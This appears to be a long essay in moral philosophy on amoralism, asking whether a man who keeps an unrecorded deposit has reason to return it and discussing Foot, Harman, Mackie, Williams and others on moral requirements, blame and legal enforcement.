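An amoralist, however, actually follows another standard. The man with the deposit admits that he morally ought to return the money, but he goes by what suits his own plans, so he can already ask why he should go by morality instead. The externalist answers that he has most *reason* to do what morality requires here. If Clarke-Doane is right, the man could accept this and still ask what to do. Very few people could ask that question sincerely, and someone who could would be stranger than any amoralist in this debate, since he would agree about all the reasons and still be looking for something to go by.

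Clarke-Doane suggests that we may not need to know what we ought to do. To decide to rescue a drowning child, we have to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that it would be good to help. Someone who stopped to check whether it would be good would seem to be thinking about the wrong thing.

An externalist can accept this, because the reason to help is that the child is drowning. People who jump in are responding to that reason, whether or not they think of it as one. The fact that it is a reason explains why they are right to jump in and why a bystander who does nothing is wrong, but learning this probably wouldn't move the bystander. Similarly, the man with the deposit has known all along that the heirs need the money, and if that doesn't move him, hearing that it is a reason is unlikely to.

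## Moral requirements without reasons, or without universal reach

Externalists have to say that the heirs' need is a reason for the man to return the money even if nothing could ever make him see it as one. Philosophers who can't believe this, and who doubt that deliberation would lead him to care, can still reject either of the other two of the four claims. They can reject moral rationalism and say that morality requires him to return the money although he may have no reason to, or they can reject the universality claim and say that morality doesn't require him to return it.

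### The guest who does not care about etiquette

Philippa Foot rejected moral rationalism in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She accepted that moral requirements are categorical in one sense, because we don't withdraw them when we learn that someone doesn't care about morality, unlike advice about trains, which we withdraw when a traveler changes his plans. Many philosophers have followed Kant in thinking that this gives moral requirements a special necessity.

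Foot points out that the same is true of etiquette. The rule that a guest should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to a guest who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. But we don't conclude that the guest or the member has a reason to comply. If the guest asks why he should bother, we have to appeal to something besides the rule, such as the host's feelings. So a rule can apply to people whatever they want without giving them any reason to follow it, and anyone who thinks moral rules are different has to explain why.

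Foot didn't think anyone had explained the sense in which we *must* do what is right. A man must go along if strong men are dragging him, someone with a bad cold must stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse must make her rounds because she has accepted the job. The man with the deposit is under no compulsion, faces no penalty and doesn't accept that the job is his. Foot suspected that the moral "must" is only a feeling left by strict moral teaching, and that we can feel bound when nothing binds us, just as we can feel as if we are falling when we aren't.

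She also denied that the indifferent man need be irrational. On her account, people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and he achieves his by getting the car. He isn't breaking a rule he has adopted, and he can consistently want other people not to do to him what he does to them. Foot concluded that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency."

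The comparison with etiquette shows that moral rationalism doesn't follow from the universality claim, but not that moral rationalism is false. An externalist can agree with Foot about the smoking room and still think that the heirs' need gives the man a reason, because it matters in a way the club's rule doesn't. Foot's point about irrationality doesn't settle this either, since Scanlon agrees that such a man may be consistent but still thinks he has a reason.

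### Volunteers

Foot expected readers to find her view dangerous. Kant thought that every motive other than respect for the moral law comes down to a person's own happiness. If he were right, people who gave up categorical requirements would be honest only when it benefited them. Foot thought his theory of human nature was faulty. A woman may care about other people's suffering and want to relieve it, without wanting gratitude or a reputation for kindness. The requirement to help them then depends on her having that aim, which isn't selfish.

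The requirement doesn't depend on her mood either. Foot's example is someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher. He should get up and work even on mornings when the thought of being one leaves him cold. Similarly, a woman who cares about her neighbors has a reason to help them even on days when she doesn't feel like it.

Honesty is harder to explain, because an honest act sometimes does nobody any good. Foot answers that an honest man may want to live openly and in good faith with his neighbors, so that it is "not all the same to him to lie and conceal." This seems true of many honest people. It would lead them to return an unrecorded deposit even to heirs who had no use for it, a case Hume found hard to explain by kindness.

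Foot offers someone who lacks these aims no reason to acquire them. She thinks we can correctly say that the man with the deposit morally *ought* to care about the heirs, but she denies that this gives him a reason to start caring. She accuses philosophers who rely on an emphatic "ought" of trying to give the word "a magic force."

Foot thought we could live with this. During the siege of Leningrad, only the citizens' loyalty to their city stood between them and the German army, and they didn't panic at the thought that this loyalty was contingent. She suggested that perhaps we too should think of ourselves as volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice. She also thought that talk about the authority of the moral law might drive some people away, because they sense that it is deceptive.

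Leningrad is an inspiring example but not a typical one. Its citizens had a common enemy, and the authorities did not rely on loyalty alone, since they shot people for stealing food. The man with the deposit never volunteered, so we can't call him a deserter. Krishna (2020), in *Volunteers and Conscripts*, asks whether a system that depends so much on what particular people care about deserves to be called a morality.

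Foot herself later rejected the comparison with etiquette, as Women in Parenthesis (2021) notes in a guide for teachers. By the time of *Natural Goodness*, she thought the indifferent man was reasoning badly.

### Moral facts that need not concern everyone

If moral requirements don't depend on reasons, we still need to know what makes them true. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) proposes that what is morally right is what would be rational from a point of view that gives impartial weight to the interests of everyone affected. Whether something serves those interests is a matter of fact, so a whole society can be mistaken about it.

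Railton thinks these facts can help explain history. Groups whose interests a society ignores tend to become discontented and press for change, as people did when they demanded the vote or the right to bargain collectively. He doesn't claim this produces steady progress, and points out that plantation slavery appeared late in world history and lasted for hundreds of years. But he expects the pressure to work best where nearly everyone can harm others and nearly everyone gains from restraint. This would explain why rules against theft and breaking promises are so widely accepted.

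On this view the man with the deposit acts wrongly, but whether he has a reason to act otherwise depends on his own aims and interests. Railton likewise says it could be true that he himself ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve neither his aims nor his interests.

He compares morality with logic. Suppose someone has confused his memories of two old acquaintances and so believes contradictory things about one of them. If the contradiction never affects what he does, he may have no more reason to search his memory for it than to leave New Jersey and hunt alligators in a Georgia swamp, in case he is ever stranded there unarmed. His beliefs are inconsistent whether or not he has a reason to correct them. Similarly, keeping the deposit is unjustifiable from an impartial point of view whether or not the man has a reason to return it.

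One could insist that he has a tiny reason to search, since almost anything might turn out to be useful. We could find everyone a tiny reason to be moral in the same way. Railton thinks this would make the claim that morality always gives reasons true but uninteresting. Schroeder's attempt to derive a reason to help people from any desire at all has the same problem.

The comparison with logic is less helpful for people who don't care. Railton explains that logic matters to us because we often want our beliefs to be true, and morality because we often want to be able to justify our conduct from more than our own standpoint. The confused man presumably wants true beliefs but has better things to do than look for this mistake. The man with the deposit doesn't want to justify himself to anyone, and Railton accepts that morality may then give him no reason to act. Railton doubts that many of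 us would think more of morality if someone proved that it served even the most repugnant ends. He would rather change how we live so that moral conduct more often makes sense given the ends people have.

David Brink also separates the truth of moral claims from their effect on a person. In the chapter *Externalist Moral Realism* (1989), he argues that morality's practical character strengthens the case for moral facts, against philosophers who hold that moral judgments can't state facts because their function is to guide action. This is plausible, since someone deciding whether to return a deposit is usually trying to get the answer right, and it is hard to see what she could get right if there were no fact about it. Her wish to do the right thing then makes the answer matter to her.

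An amoralist has no such wish. Klassen (1997), in *The case for externalism in moral theory*, describes the connection between morality and reasons on this kind of view as "purely contingent". Copp (1991), in *Moral realism*, a critical notice of Brink's book, objects that Brink can't explain what is normative about moral judgments. Railton's theory faces the same difficulty. Suppose returning the deposit would be best from an impartial point of view. The man can accept this as he might accept that returning it would please the neighbors. We need to explain why the first fact amounts to a *requirement* on him and the second doesn't.

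### Applying to someone and having authority

Put bluntly, this objection is that morality would have no more authority than a game. Morality differs from chess because a chess player can stop playing, and then the rules no longer apply to her, but an amoralist can't escape moral criticism by announcing that he has stopped taking part in morality.

Most of us also care far more about theft than about chess. But the rules of etiquette apply even to people who want nothing to do with them, and the man doesn't share our concern about theft. So these differences explain why his conduct matters to us, but not why it should matter to him.

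We can easily invent standards that apply to everyone but give no one a reason to comply. Suppose we made up a rule that people whose surnames have an odd number of letters must hop on Tuesdays. The rule would apply to an enormous number of people, and nearly all of them would be violating it, but none would have any reason to hop. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, points out that people can even have a legal obligation and no reason to comply, if there is no penalty and no moral reason to observe that law.

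A standard has authority over someone if the fact that it rules out an act helps to settle whether that person should do it. *Normativity and Moral Psychology*, a paper on Nietzsche, who denied that morality has authority, says that if morality is authoritative, then one ought categorically to comply with it. This has to be the "ought" we use when we ask what to do once we know what morality, etiquette and the law require. If it were the moral "ought", morality would have authority trivially, just as etiquette has authority by the "ought" of etiquette. So saying that morality has authority over the amoralist means that its requirements give him reasons, or reflect reasons he already has.

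The best candidate for a standard that passes this test is the rule that we must take the means to our ends. Foot relied on this rule when she said that people are irrational if they defeat their own purposes. If a man ignored the rule and told us that he had never cared about taking the means to his ends, we would still criticize him.

Korsgaard argued that someone who accepts this rule has no special reason to find other categorical requirements puzzling. But if Foot denies the rule's authority, the amoralist's way of life has no more authority than morality does.

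Foot could reply that a man who ignores the rule about means frustrates something he wants. This difference explains why the rule is so hard to dismiss. But unless we already think that a person's own wants are the only source of reasons, it doesn't show that only the rule about means has authority. Foot's view is therefore a good way to preserve morality if reasons internalism is true, but her comparison with etiquette gives us no independent ground for thinking that it is.

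### The contented employee of Murder, Incorporated

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman gives the man's lack of a reason more weight than Foot does. He concludes that if a demand gives a person no reason to act, it isn't a moral demand on that person.

Harman's thesis is about what he calls inner judgments, which are judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong *of that person* to do it. He holds that they imply that the person has reasons to act and that the speaker approves of those reasons. He takes such reasons to come from a person's goals, desires and intentions, so on his view we can make inner judgments only about people we assume share certain motives with us.

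Harman's best-known example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated. He grew up learning to respect the members of the "family" and despise everyone else. His assignment is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we argued that he ought not to do it, he would be amused. Harman thinks that saying he ought not to kill Ortcutt would be a misuse of language, since it would imply that our moral considerations carry some weight with him. We can still call him a criminal, say that it is terrible that such murders happen, and send the police after him.

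Harman also thinks it sounds odd, and "too weak", to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He explains this by saying that we think Hitler was beyond the reach of the considerations we would appeal to. The scale of the crime doesn't explain the oddity. Someone with a favorable view of Stalin might believe that he had millions of people killed with great anguish, to prevent something even worse, and this person could say without oddity that Stalin ought not to have done it.

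Harman concludes that "ought" claims are incomplete in the way that claims about being large are. A dog can be large for a Chihuahua but not for a dog, and there is no further question of whether it is simply large. Likewise, a claim that someone ought to do something relates a person and an act to certain considerations and motives, though we seldom mention the motives. He suggests that the motives are intentions to keep to an implicit agreement, on the understanding that others intend to keep to it too.

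In his 1978 paper he gives an argument that doesn't depend on how such remarks sound:

1. A moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect that isn't itself a moral one.
2. Some people, such as certain professional criminals, don't accept a demand that applies to most of us, like the demand not to kill, and their failure to accept it has no such cause.
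3. No deeper moral demand, applying both to them and to us, explains the difference.
4. So people can be subject to different moral demands, all the way down.

Step 1 combines moral rationalism with a form of reasons internalism, and step 2 is close to the indifference claim. Harman in effect accepts three of the four claims and infers that the universality claim is false. The inference is valid, but Foot would reject the moral rationalism in step 1, and Scanlon would reject the internalism.

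Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, explains the linguistic evidence differently. He agrees that lecturing the gangster is dubious, but he thinks this is because the lecture would be pointless rather than senseless. It would be senseless to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian. But the gangster would understand us if we told him that he *ought* to kill Ortcutt and get it over with, and he might even agree. If that remark makes sense, so does its denial. Lomasky also imagines talking to a Kantian who hates murder but worries that the gangster has promised to do the job. It would be useful to tell the Kantian that the gangster ought not to do it.

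Foot could use the same explanation. It sounds odd to tell the man with the deposit that he must return the money and then concede that he has no reason to. But we usually tell people what they must do in the hope that they will do it, which suggests that we think they have a reason to. The oddity might come from this suggestion and not from a contradiction.

On Harman's view, we can say that Hitler was evil but can't truly say that he ought not to have acted as he did. Railton finds this stranger than the judgment Harman wanted to avoid. Railton adds that if moral duties depended on having a reason to obey them, people could escape their duties just by having "knavish desires."

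Harman's *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* describes how he tests his students' intuitions by asking them to imagine invulnerable Martians who don't care about human beings and have no reason at all not to harm us. Some students say at once that it wouldn't be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Others say that it would be, then take it back when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third group protests that the Martians must have a *moral* reason, and that they thought he meant only reasons of self-interest. Harman doesn't mention any student who says that harming us would be wrong even though the Martians have no reason not to. That would be Foot's answer in 1972, and Harman's questions seem to discourage it, since he asks whether something can be wrong of the Martians if they have no reason not to do it.

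The man with the deposit is a harder case for Harman than the Martians. He lives among us, accepted a friend's money and let the friend believe he would look after it. If he has never intended to keep to any agreement of this kind, Harman would have to say that it isn't wrong of him to keep the money, although we could call him a traitor. When the man says, "I ought to return it," he can only be speaking in relation to other people's morality. Most of us would think his secret intention made things worse, so it is strange that on Harman's view it releases him from the obligation.

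### An authority that nothing has

Harman admits that many people may use moral words in a way that presupposes universal demands. He thinks that once they stop believing in such demands, they could either drop moral words, as people drop racist terms when they see what those terms presuppose, or revise them, as Einstein revised "simultaneous". Harman prefers revision. He points out that people talked about motion long before they knew that it is relative, and that it would be implausible to say that everything they said about it was false.

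Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce think that moral claims are untrue. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that when people make ordinary moral judgments, they imply that morality has an objective authority to direct us regardless of what we want. He thought that something with this authority would be utterly unlike anything else we know of.

Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), discusses a gladiator who never chose to fight. The rules of combat apply to him anyway, and they may prohibit him from throwing sand in his opponent's eyes. But if throwing sand would save his life, nobody thinks the rule gives him any reason not to. Joyce thinks that when we condemn a murderer, we mean more than that he broke a rule of this kind. If Joyce is right, Foot has preserved something that looks like morality but lacks the authority we took morality to have.

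Error theorists therefore agree with moral rationalists about what a moral requirement would have to be, but conclude that there aren't any. Surprisingly, this means the amoralist is wrong to believe that he is under moral requirements. The man with the deposit thinks that he is morally required to return the money and doesn't care, whereas Mackie would tell him that he isn't required to. It doesn't follow that he is morally *entitled* to keep it, because that would be another moral claim, and the heirs have no moral right to it either.

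To reach this conclusion, error theorists need to show that no reasons apply to people regardless of what they care about. Parfit's example of future agony is evidence against this, though it isn't a moral example. Error theorists also need to show that nothing would count as a moral requirement without the claim to authority. Evidence for this is hard to find. If we convinced people that the man had no reason to return the money, some of them would probably say that he wasn't really obliged to, like Harman's second group of students. Others would still call his conduct wrong, as Foot did.

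This makes the disagreement between Foot and the error theorists look smaller. They agree that the man may have no reason to return the money, but disagree about whether the word "wrong" can still apply if he has none. Mackie and Joyce didn't want people to stop using the word altogether. Mackie thought we could go on making moral rules as long as we understood that we were making them, and Joyce suggested that morality might be a useful fiction that helps us resist temptation.

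### Doing without morality

Ronald de Sousa goes further in *Why It's OK to Be Amoral* (2024), where he recommends giving up moral thinking. He thinks moral convictions are projections of our emotional responses, not false beliefs, so he doesn't accept the error theory. In his view, morality does us no good. He complains that it is supposed to outweigh every other consideration, extends to almost every choice, and encourages guilt and self-righteousness.

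He also accuses moralists of counting reasons twice. If keeping the deposit would leave the heirs in need, that is a reason to return it. A moralist adds, as a second reason, that keeping it would be immoral, but it would be immoral only because of what it would do to the heirs. De Sousa thinks the original reason is enough. He believes that reasons rest on desires, and that someone who wants to be kind and fair can, without thinking about what is right, do nearly everything a moralist would do.

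De Sousa is right that wrongness shouldn't count as an extra harm. But we can call a reason "moral" just to say what kind of reason it is, for instance that it concerns how our acts affect other people. The label adds no weight, so nothing is counted twice, and other reasons can still outweigh a moral one, as many moral philosophers accept. Moral reasons turn up everywhere, since almost anything we do can affect somebody, but this is less alarming if they can be outweighed. Guilt isn't peculiar to morality either, since people also feel guilty about things like skipping the gym.

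Wanting to do what is right also helps when other desires fail to motivate us. A woman holding a deposit for a dead friend's heirs might be glad to give it to them until she meets them and finds them rich and insufferable. If she cares only about their welfare, she may decide that they don't need it. If she also cares about doing what she ought to do, she has a motive that doesn't depend on liking them. De Sousa can reply that she might simply want to keep faith with her friend, as Foot's honest man would. But if she wonders what keeping faith requires of her, and whether she would be letting her friend down, she doesn't seem to have given up any part of moral thinking.

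She may also wonder whether she *should* care about things she doesn't care about now. This question is hard to ask if she follows de Sousa's advice and replaces "ought" with "want". Perhaps she wants to have different wants, but she can also ask whether she should want that. De Sousa seems to object to judging our desires by any standard, and people do that when they worry about their health or taste as well as about right and wrong.

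The man with the deposit could follow de Sousa's advice without changing anything he does, because he already acts on what he wants. De Sousa would presumably return the money, since he cares about not harming people. On his view, he could say that he dislikes what the man does and wishes the man cared more about the heirs, but he couldn't say that the man ought to.

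## Blaming and restraining people who do not care

Suppose the heirs find out that the man kept the deposit, but he has already bought the car. They are furious and want their 10,000 back, and some want him imprisoned. If Williams is right, and the man is as indifferent as we have supposed, he never had a reason to give them the money. It then isn't obvious that they can blame him for keeping it, or that anyone may force him to pay.

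### The argument from blame

When the heirs say that the man with the deposit ought to be ashamed of himself, they seem to imply that there was some reason for him to act differently. Several philosophers have used this to argue for reasons that don't depend on what a person cares about. The legal philosopher John Gardner quotes Williams's own statement of the argument, which concerns a man who neglects his wife and has no motivation to care about her. We think we can blame this man, so if blame implies reasons, it seems to imply reasons that people have whatever their motives. The man with the deposit likewise seems blameworthy for keeping the money, although nothing he cared about gave him a reason to return it. Shafer-Landau's argument from blame to reasons has the same form.

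*A Defense of Reasons-Internalism* (Stringer 2011) sets out and rejects two arguments from Shafer-Landau that blaming someone for an act implies he had a reason not to do it. The first is that any fair system of blame has to allow excuses, and "I had no reason to do anything else" looks like a very good one. The second is that to blame someone is to find a failing in him, and a person who ignores a rule that gives him no reason to follow it needn't have any failing.

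Stringer replies that having no reason to act otherwise is a defense against the charge of irrationality, not the charge of immorality. He recognizes as moral excuses that a person didn't understand what he was doing, or that something outside his control made him do it. If Anton Chigurh, the calm and efficient killer in *No Country for Old Men*, has no reason to spare people, we can't call him irrational, but hardly anyone would think he has an excuse. Stringer accepts that a man who ignores the norms of being "a real man" may have nothing wrong with him, but he thinks Chigurh's complete lack of respect for morality is a terrible flaw of character and enough to blame him for.

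"I didn't know the gun was loaded" sounds like an excuse and "I had no reason to spare him" does not, but that may be because we don't believe the second claim. Most people who watch Chigurh kill someone think the victim's life was a reason for him not to. Their refusal to excuse him is therefore no evidence of whether they would excuse him if they thought he had no such reason.

Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, supports the link between blame and reasons by saying more about what blame is. He doesn't mean just finding fault. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he means an attitude like resentment, which addresses a demand to the wrongdoer to answer for what he did and to feel guilty about it. Someone who can show that he had good enough reasons for his act has met the demand, because he has justified himself. The argument then goes:

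1. An act is morally wrong only if it would be blameworthy to do it without an excuse.
2. We can't coherently blame someone for doing what we accept he had sufficient reason to do, all things considered.
3. So nobody ever has sufficient reason, all things considered, to do what is morally wrong.

This conclusion is stronger than Shafer-Landau's. It implies that the man had more than a small reason to return the money, and that his wish for a car didn't outweigh that reason. It also contradicts Foot's 1972 view, since she called such a man a villain while allowing that he might have no reason to behave better.

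Darwall accepts that some moral criticism doesn't imply that the person lacked sufficient reason for what they did. We can think less of the painter Gauguin for leaving his family to work in Tahiti and still allow that the paintings he hoped to make gave him sufficient reason to go. We can't allow this if we say he was culpable. An internalist could therefore hold Chigurh in the lowest possible esteem without claiming anything about his reasons, but would have to give up asking him, "How could you?"

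Darwall's argument has a gap between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is about what people must believe when they blame someone, and that belief might be false. If there are no external reasons, perhaps nobody should blame an amoralist in Darwall's sense, and, by step 1, the amoralist does nothing wrong. Harman accepted something close to this. Still, most of us are more confident that the man is blameworthy than we are of any theory of reasons, so the argument gives us some grounds for doubting internalism.

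Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that the man is irrational. If ignoring a decisive reason were always irrational, every blameworthy person would be irrational, which is hard to believe of someone as clear-headed as Chigurh. Scanlon's narrower use of "irrational" avoids the problem, because on his view a person can miss a decisive reason and still have consistent attitudes.

### A wish for respect

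In his essay on the obscurity of blame, Williams tries to explain blame without external reasons. He notes that most people want the respect of those they respect. Blaming such a person is roughly telling him that he had a reason to act otherwise. This may not have been true when he acted, but because he wants our respect and now knows what we expect of him, it has in a way become true. Williams calls this "a proleptic invocation of a reason", where "proleptic" means treating something as already so. According to Queloz, Miranda Fricker has developed this suggestion into an account of how internalists can understand claims about reasons made to an unconvinced person. The speaker hopes that making the claim will help to make it true.

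Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, compares this to lending a car to a teenager who isn't quite trustworthy and telling him, "I trust you." The trust may help make him trustworthy. Tsai also describes how the same rebuke can work on different people, using the example of a man who barges into a colleague's office without knocking and is blamed for it. If he values privacy and was merely careless, she only has to remind him. If he values it a little, her anger may lead him to give it more weight. If he doesn't value it at all but wants her to think well of him, he learns that her good opinion depends on his knocking, which gives him a reason to knock.

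At first he will knock only to please her. Tsai calls this a moral second best and compares the man to a child who shares his toys to avoid a time-out. With practice, the child may come to share because it is fair, and the man may come to care about privacy itself.

Suppose the man with the deposit respects a woman who hears what he did and is appalled. On Williams's view, he now has a reason to repay the heirs. Whether he had one before depends on what he wanted from her. If he wanted only to *have* her respect, he had no such reason while the secret was safe, which is Hume's difficulty with reputation as a motive for honesty. If he wanted to *deserve* her respect, he had a reason to return the money all along, whether or not she knew, but then he wasn't as indifferent as we supposed.

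Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, objects that when we blame people, we are often not hoping to appeal to their wish for respect. If someone apologizes by saying he would have behaved differently had he realized how upset we would be, we may well find this insulting, because he treats our being upset as the problem and ignores why we are upset. Bagley's main example is from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox, who once had a mistress, refuses to let his wife Margaret spend a night at his house with her sister Helen, because Helen has had a lover. Margaret tells him that he has done what Helen has done. She wants him to see the connection, not to apologize for the sake of peace. He accuses her of blackmail, and she later decides to leave him.

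Bagley thinks that anger like Margaret's is puzzling. If sound deliberation would lead Henry to see the connection, he has only made a mistake, and she could correct it without hostility. If no sound deliberation could lead him there, her anger is futile. Bagley answers that there is often no fact about what a person *would* conclude, because his values leave more than one conclusion open. Henry could reason soundly from what he cares about either to seeing that he has been unfair or to dismissing the thought. Margaret's anger is a demand that he reach the first conclusion, and it includes a readiness to oppose him if he doesn't. This fits well with Williams's refusal to set precise limits on deliberation, and it lets the blamer appeal to the offense itself and not just to the offender's wish for approval.

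Neither account helps with a man who has no wish for anyone's respect and whose values give him no way to come to care about the heirs. Tsai says he is beyond blame's reach. Bagley thinks it would even be demeaning to keep wanting recognition from him, because that would give him power over us. We would do better to feel contempt, have nothing more to do with him, and express our outrage to other people. Ng (2022), in *Blame Without Reasons*, explains that Williams turned to proleptic reasons because tying blame to what the offender already cares about would conflict with our everyday understanding of its scope. Proleptic reasons widen the scope of blame, but not far enough. When people blame unrepentant murderers and long-dead tyrants, they mean that these men are to blame, not merely that it would be useful to let others know how they feel. Williams explains this belief less well than he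 explains how blame changes people.

Tsai is also uneasy about cases where blame does change someone. Williams wrote that blame operates "in a space between coercion and full deliberative co-operation". If a person already shares our values, we can rely on reasons he accepts. The less he shares them, the more we have to rely on his fear of losing our respect, and the closer we come to manipulating him. It would be nasty, for example, to win an argument about dinner by telling a friend, "If we go for fast food, I won't respect you." Tsai's worry doesn't show that the appalled woman should say nothing to the man who kept the money, because she can mean what she says about the heirs, and her respect for him may really depend on how he treats them.

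### Cannot care and does not care

Some philosophers think that blaming a person who is incapable of moral concern is unfair or makes no sense. In 1987, Gary Watson described blame as a demand that we address to someone who can understand it. He discussed Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate their unfinished hamburgers. Watson observed that Harris's heartlessness made him quite unsuitable as a partner in moral conversation, but that it also made people angrier. Bagley suggests that much of this anger was addressed to third parties, and notes that Harris's fellow prisoners mainly reacted with rejection or disgust.

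Psychopaths are the usual test case. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, lists several reasons philosophers have given for denying that they are responsible, including lack of moral understanding and incapacity for attitudes like resentment. Neil Levy appeals to "mental time travel", the ability to re-experience one's past and imagine one's future. He thinks we need this ability to understand what a person is and why persons matter. Psychopaths are poor at it, so on his view they can't intend the distinct harm of wronging a person, even if they know they are hurting someone.

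David Shoemaker distinguishes several kinds of responsibility, and the blog post *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* uses two of them. An act is *attributable* to a person if it expresses his character, and in this sense psychopaths are responsible for their cruelty. A person is *accountable* if he is an appropriate target of resentment and punishment, which on a common view requires the ability to respond to reasons. We can therefore call a psychopath cruel and still doubt that he deserves to suffer for it.

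In *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021), a reply to the philosopher Dana Nelkin, Matthew Talbert argues that victims have grounds to resent a psychopath who hurts them. A psychopath may be unable to think about anyone's moral standing, but he understands reasons in general, since he can think that wanting a beer is a reason to rob a store. Talbert holds that he can therefore also judge, "Your pain is no reason for me not to act," and that acting on this judgment expresses contempt for the victim. A crocodile can hurt someone badly, but Talbert thinks its victim has no such grounds for resentment, because a crocodile doesn't judge that anything is or isn't a reason and so doesn't act with contempt.

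Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion from a different account of blame. According to Bagley, Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to change what we intend toward him and expect of him because his attitudes have damaged our relationship, or the one we could have had. If a man shows that my life means nothing to him, I have good reason to stop trusting him, even if he could never have felt differently.

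These philosophers disagree less than it seems, because they defend different reactions. Scanlon's blame doesn't require that the offender be able to answer it, while Watson's does. Talbert does challenge Watson, because he defends resentment itself. Whether his argument succeeds depends on whether a person can hold another in contempt without any idea of the respect he is withholding. Someone who has never grasped that other people's pain could count for anything seems closer to the crocodile than Talbert allows, unlike someone who has grasped this and decides that their pain doesn't count for him.

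Whether a psychopath is excused because he *cannot* care also depends on what he can't do. If he can't recognize that other people's distress gives him a reason to act, much as a color-blind driver can't see that a light is red, he has a plausible excuse. But the better studies of prisoners suggest that most psychopaths can identify moral wrongs fairly well. If he recognizes the reason but isn't moved by it, his excuse is much weaker, because if being unmoved by other people's suffering were enough to escape blame, the worst people would escape it most easily.

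As far as we know, the man with the deposit has neither of these incapacities, since he had a friend and understands what he owes the heirs. The indifference claim implies only that no sound deliberation from his present concerns would lead him to care about them. He may still be capable of the kind of conversion McDowell describes. So even if Watson, Levy and Shoemaker are right about some psychopaths, the heirs may still be entitled to resent him. We seldom know whether someone who doesn't care about us could have cared, so we have reason to be slow to treat anyone as beyond blame.

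### Making him pay

The heirs can go to court without settling any of this. A judge has to decide whether the money was theirs and whether the man kept it. She doesn't have to show that returning it would serve anything he cares about. She can explain her decision to him, and he can follow the explanation because he understands why the heirs want the money and why other people want courts to protect it. He may still see no reason to cooperate. The heirs' right to the money and the reasons other people have to enforce the order justify it.

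Similarly, if Chigurh attacks you, you may defend yourself without first deciding whether he has a reason to spare you. You may also defend yourself against a sleepwalker with a knife, who isn't to blame for anything. What you may do depends mainly on how dangerous the attacker is and how much force you need to stop him. This is why a society can detain a dangerous psychopath even if Shoemaker is right that the psychopath isn't accountable.

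Punishment is harder to justify, because it does more than stop someone or make him give back what he took. If we imprison people because they deserve to suffer for what they did, we have to know whether they are accountable, but if we do it to deter crime, we only need to know whether threats work. The threat of prison also gives an amoralist a reason of the kind Williams recognizes, since he wants to stay out of prison. It would probably influence him more than it would an impulsive psychopath, who may not think ahead.

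Someone might object that we may use force against a person only if we can justify it *to him*. If this means that he has to accept the justification, any thief could veto the law against theft. If it means that he would accept it if he were reasonable, we are back to disputing whether a reasonable person would care about the heirs. But even if the man cares only about himself, he has some reasons to accept a system of courts, since he would call the police if someone stole his car.

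That gives him a reason to want the law to exist, but not to obey it when he can safely break it. On Williams's reading of the *Republic*, Plato saw this weakness in any theory that treats justice as an agreement for mutual protection, because such an agreement offers nothing to a man clever and powerful enough to do without it. Williams adds that people who share no ethical outlook may still negotiate a truce because they all fear disaster, but such truces are unstable unless something outside them enforces them.

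There are limits on the force people may use against an amoralist, even if he respects none himself. The heirs may recover their 10,000, but they may not burn down the man's house, and they owe him this restraint even though he wouldn't show it to them. This is hard to explain if morality is based on mutual advantage, as Gauthier holds. On most other theories, we have duties to people because they can suffer or make choices, and an amoralist can do both.

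### Laws for people whom argument does not reach

Aristotle turns to law at the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, after conceding that argument can do little for people with bad habits. He reports the view that lawmakers should appeal to what is noble when they address people with good habits, punish those who disobey, and banish the incurable. On this view, a good man will listen to reason, while a bad man who wants only pleasure needs correcting by pain, "like a beast of burden".

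Aristotle wants law to shape habits as well as threaten punishment. It should regulate how children grow up and what adults do, so that decent conduct becomes familiar and stops being painful. He argues that a father's orders lack the necessary force. People also resent anyone who opposes their impulses, even rightly, but they don't resent the law in the same way when it requires what is good. He complains that nearly every city except Sparta neglects this regulation and leaves each man to lay down the law for his own wife and children, like the Cyclops in Homer.

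This is more promising for the next generation than for the man with the deposit, whose habits have already formed. It also gives lawmakers great power over how people live, and Sparta is a worrying model. Its citizens trained from childhood for courage and obedience and lived off the labor of a subject population whom they terrorized.

In his essay "Of the Independency of Parliament", quoted by Pigden, Hume endorses the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man must be supposed a knave" who acts only from private interest. The constitution should then make it in his interest to serve the public. Hume admits it is strange that a maxim should be true in politics and false in fact, but explains that people are more honest in private than in public life. A concern for honor restrains an individual, but a member of a party can count on his own side to approve of whatever he does for it.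 And since assemblies decide by majority, an assembly will act from self-interest if most of its members do.

According to Pigden, Jeremy Bentham extended the idea from politics to social institutions generally and called it the "Duty and Interest Junction Principle". Applied to the unrecorded deposit, the principle suggests keeping records of deposits. If the friend had got a receipt and left a copy with his sister, the man would have had a reason even he could appreciate to return the money. Wills, witnesses and audits protect us from people whose characters we can't judge, without anyone having to prove that those people have moral reasons.

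But institutions can't guard against knaves at every level. Someone has to check the receipts, and someone else has to check that person. Having officials watch one another helps, because each may gain by exposing the others, but they may gain more by colluding in secret. At some point, we need a clerk who would refuse a bribe even if nobody would discover it. Applying Hume's maxim outside politics can also harm relationships. A man who demands a notarized contract before lending his friend a book protects the book, but he will probably lose the friend.

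### Who the justification is for

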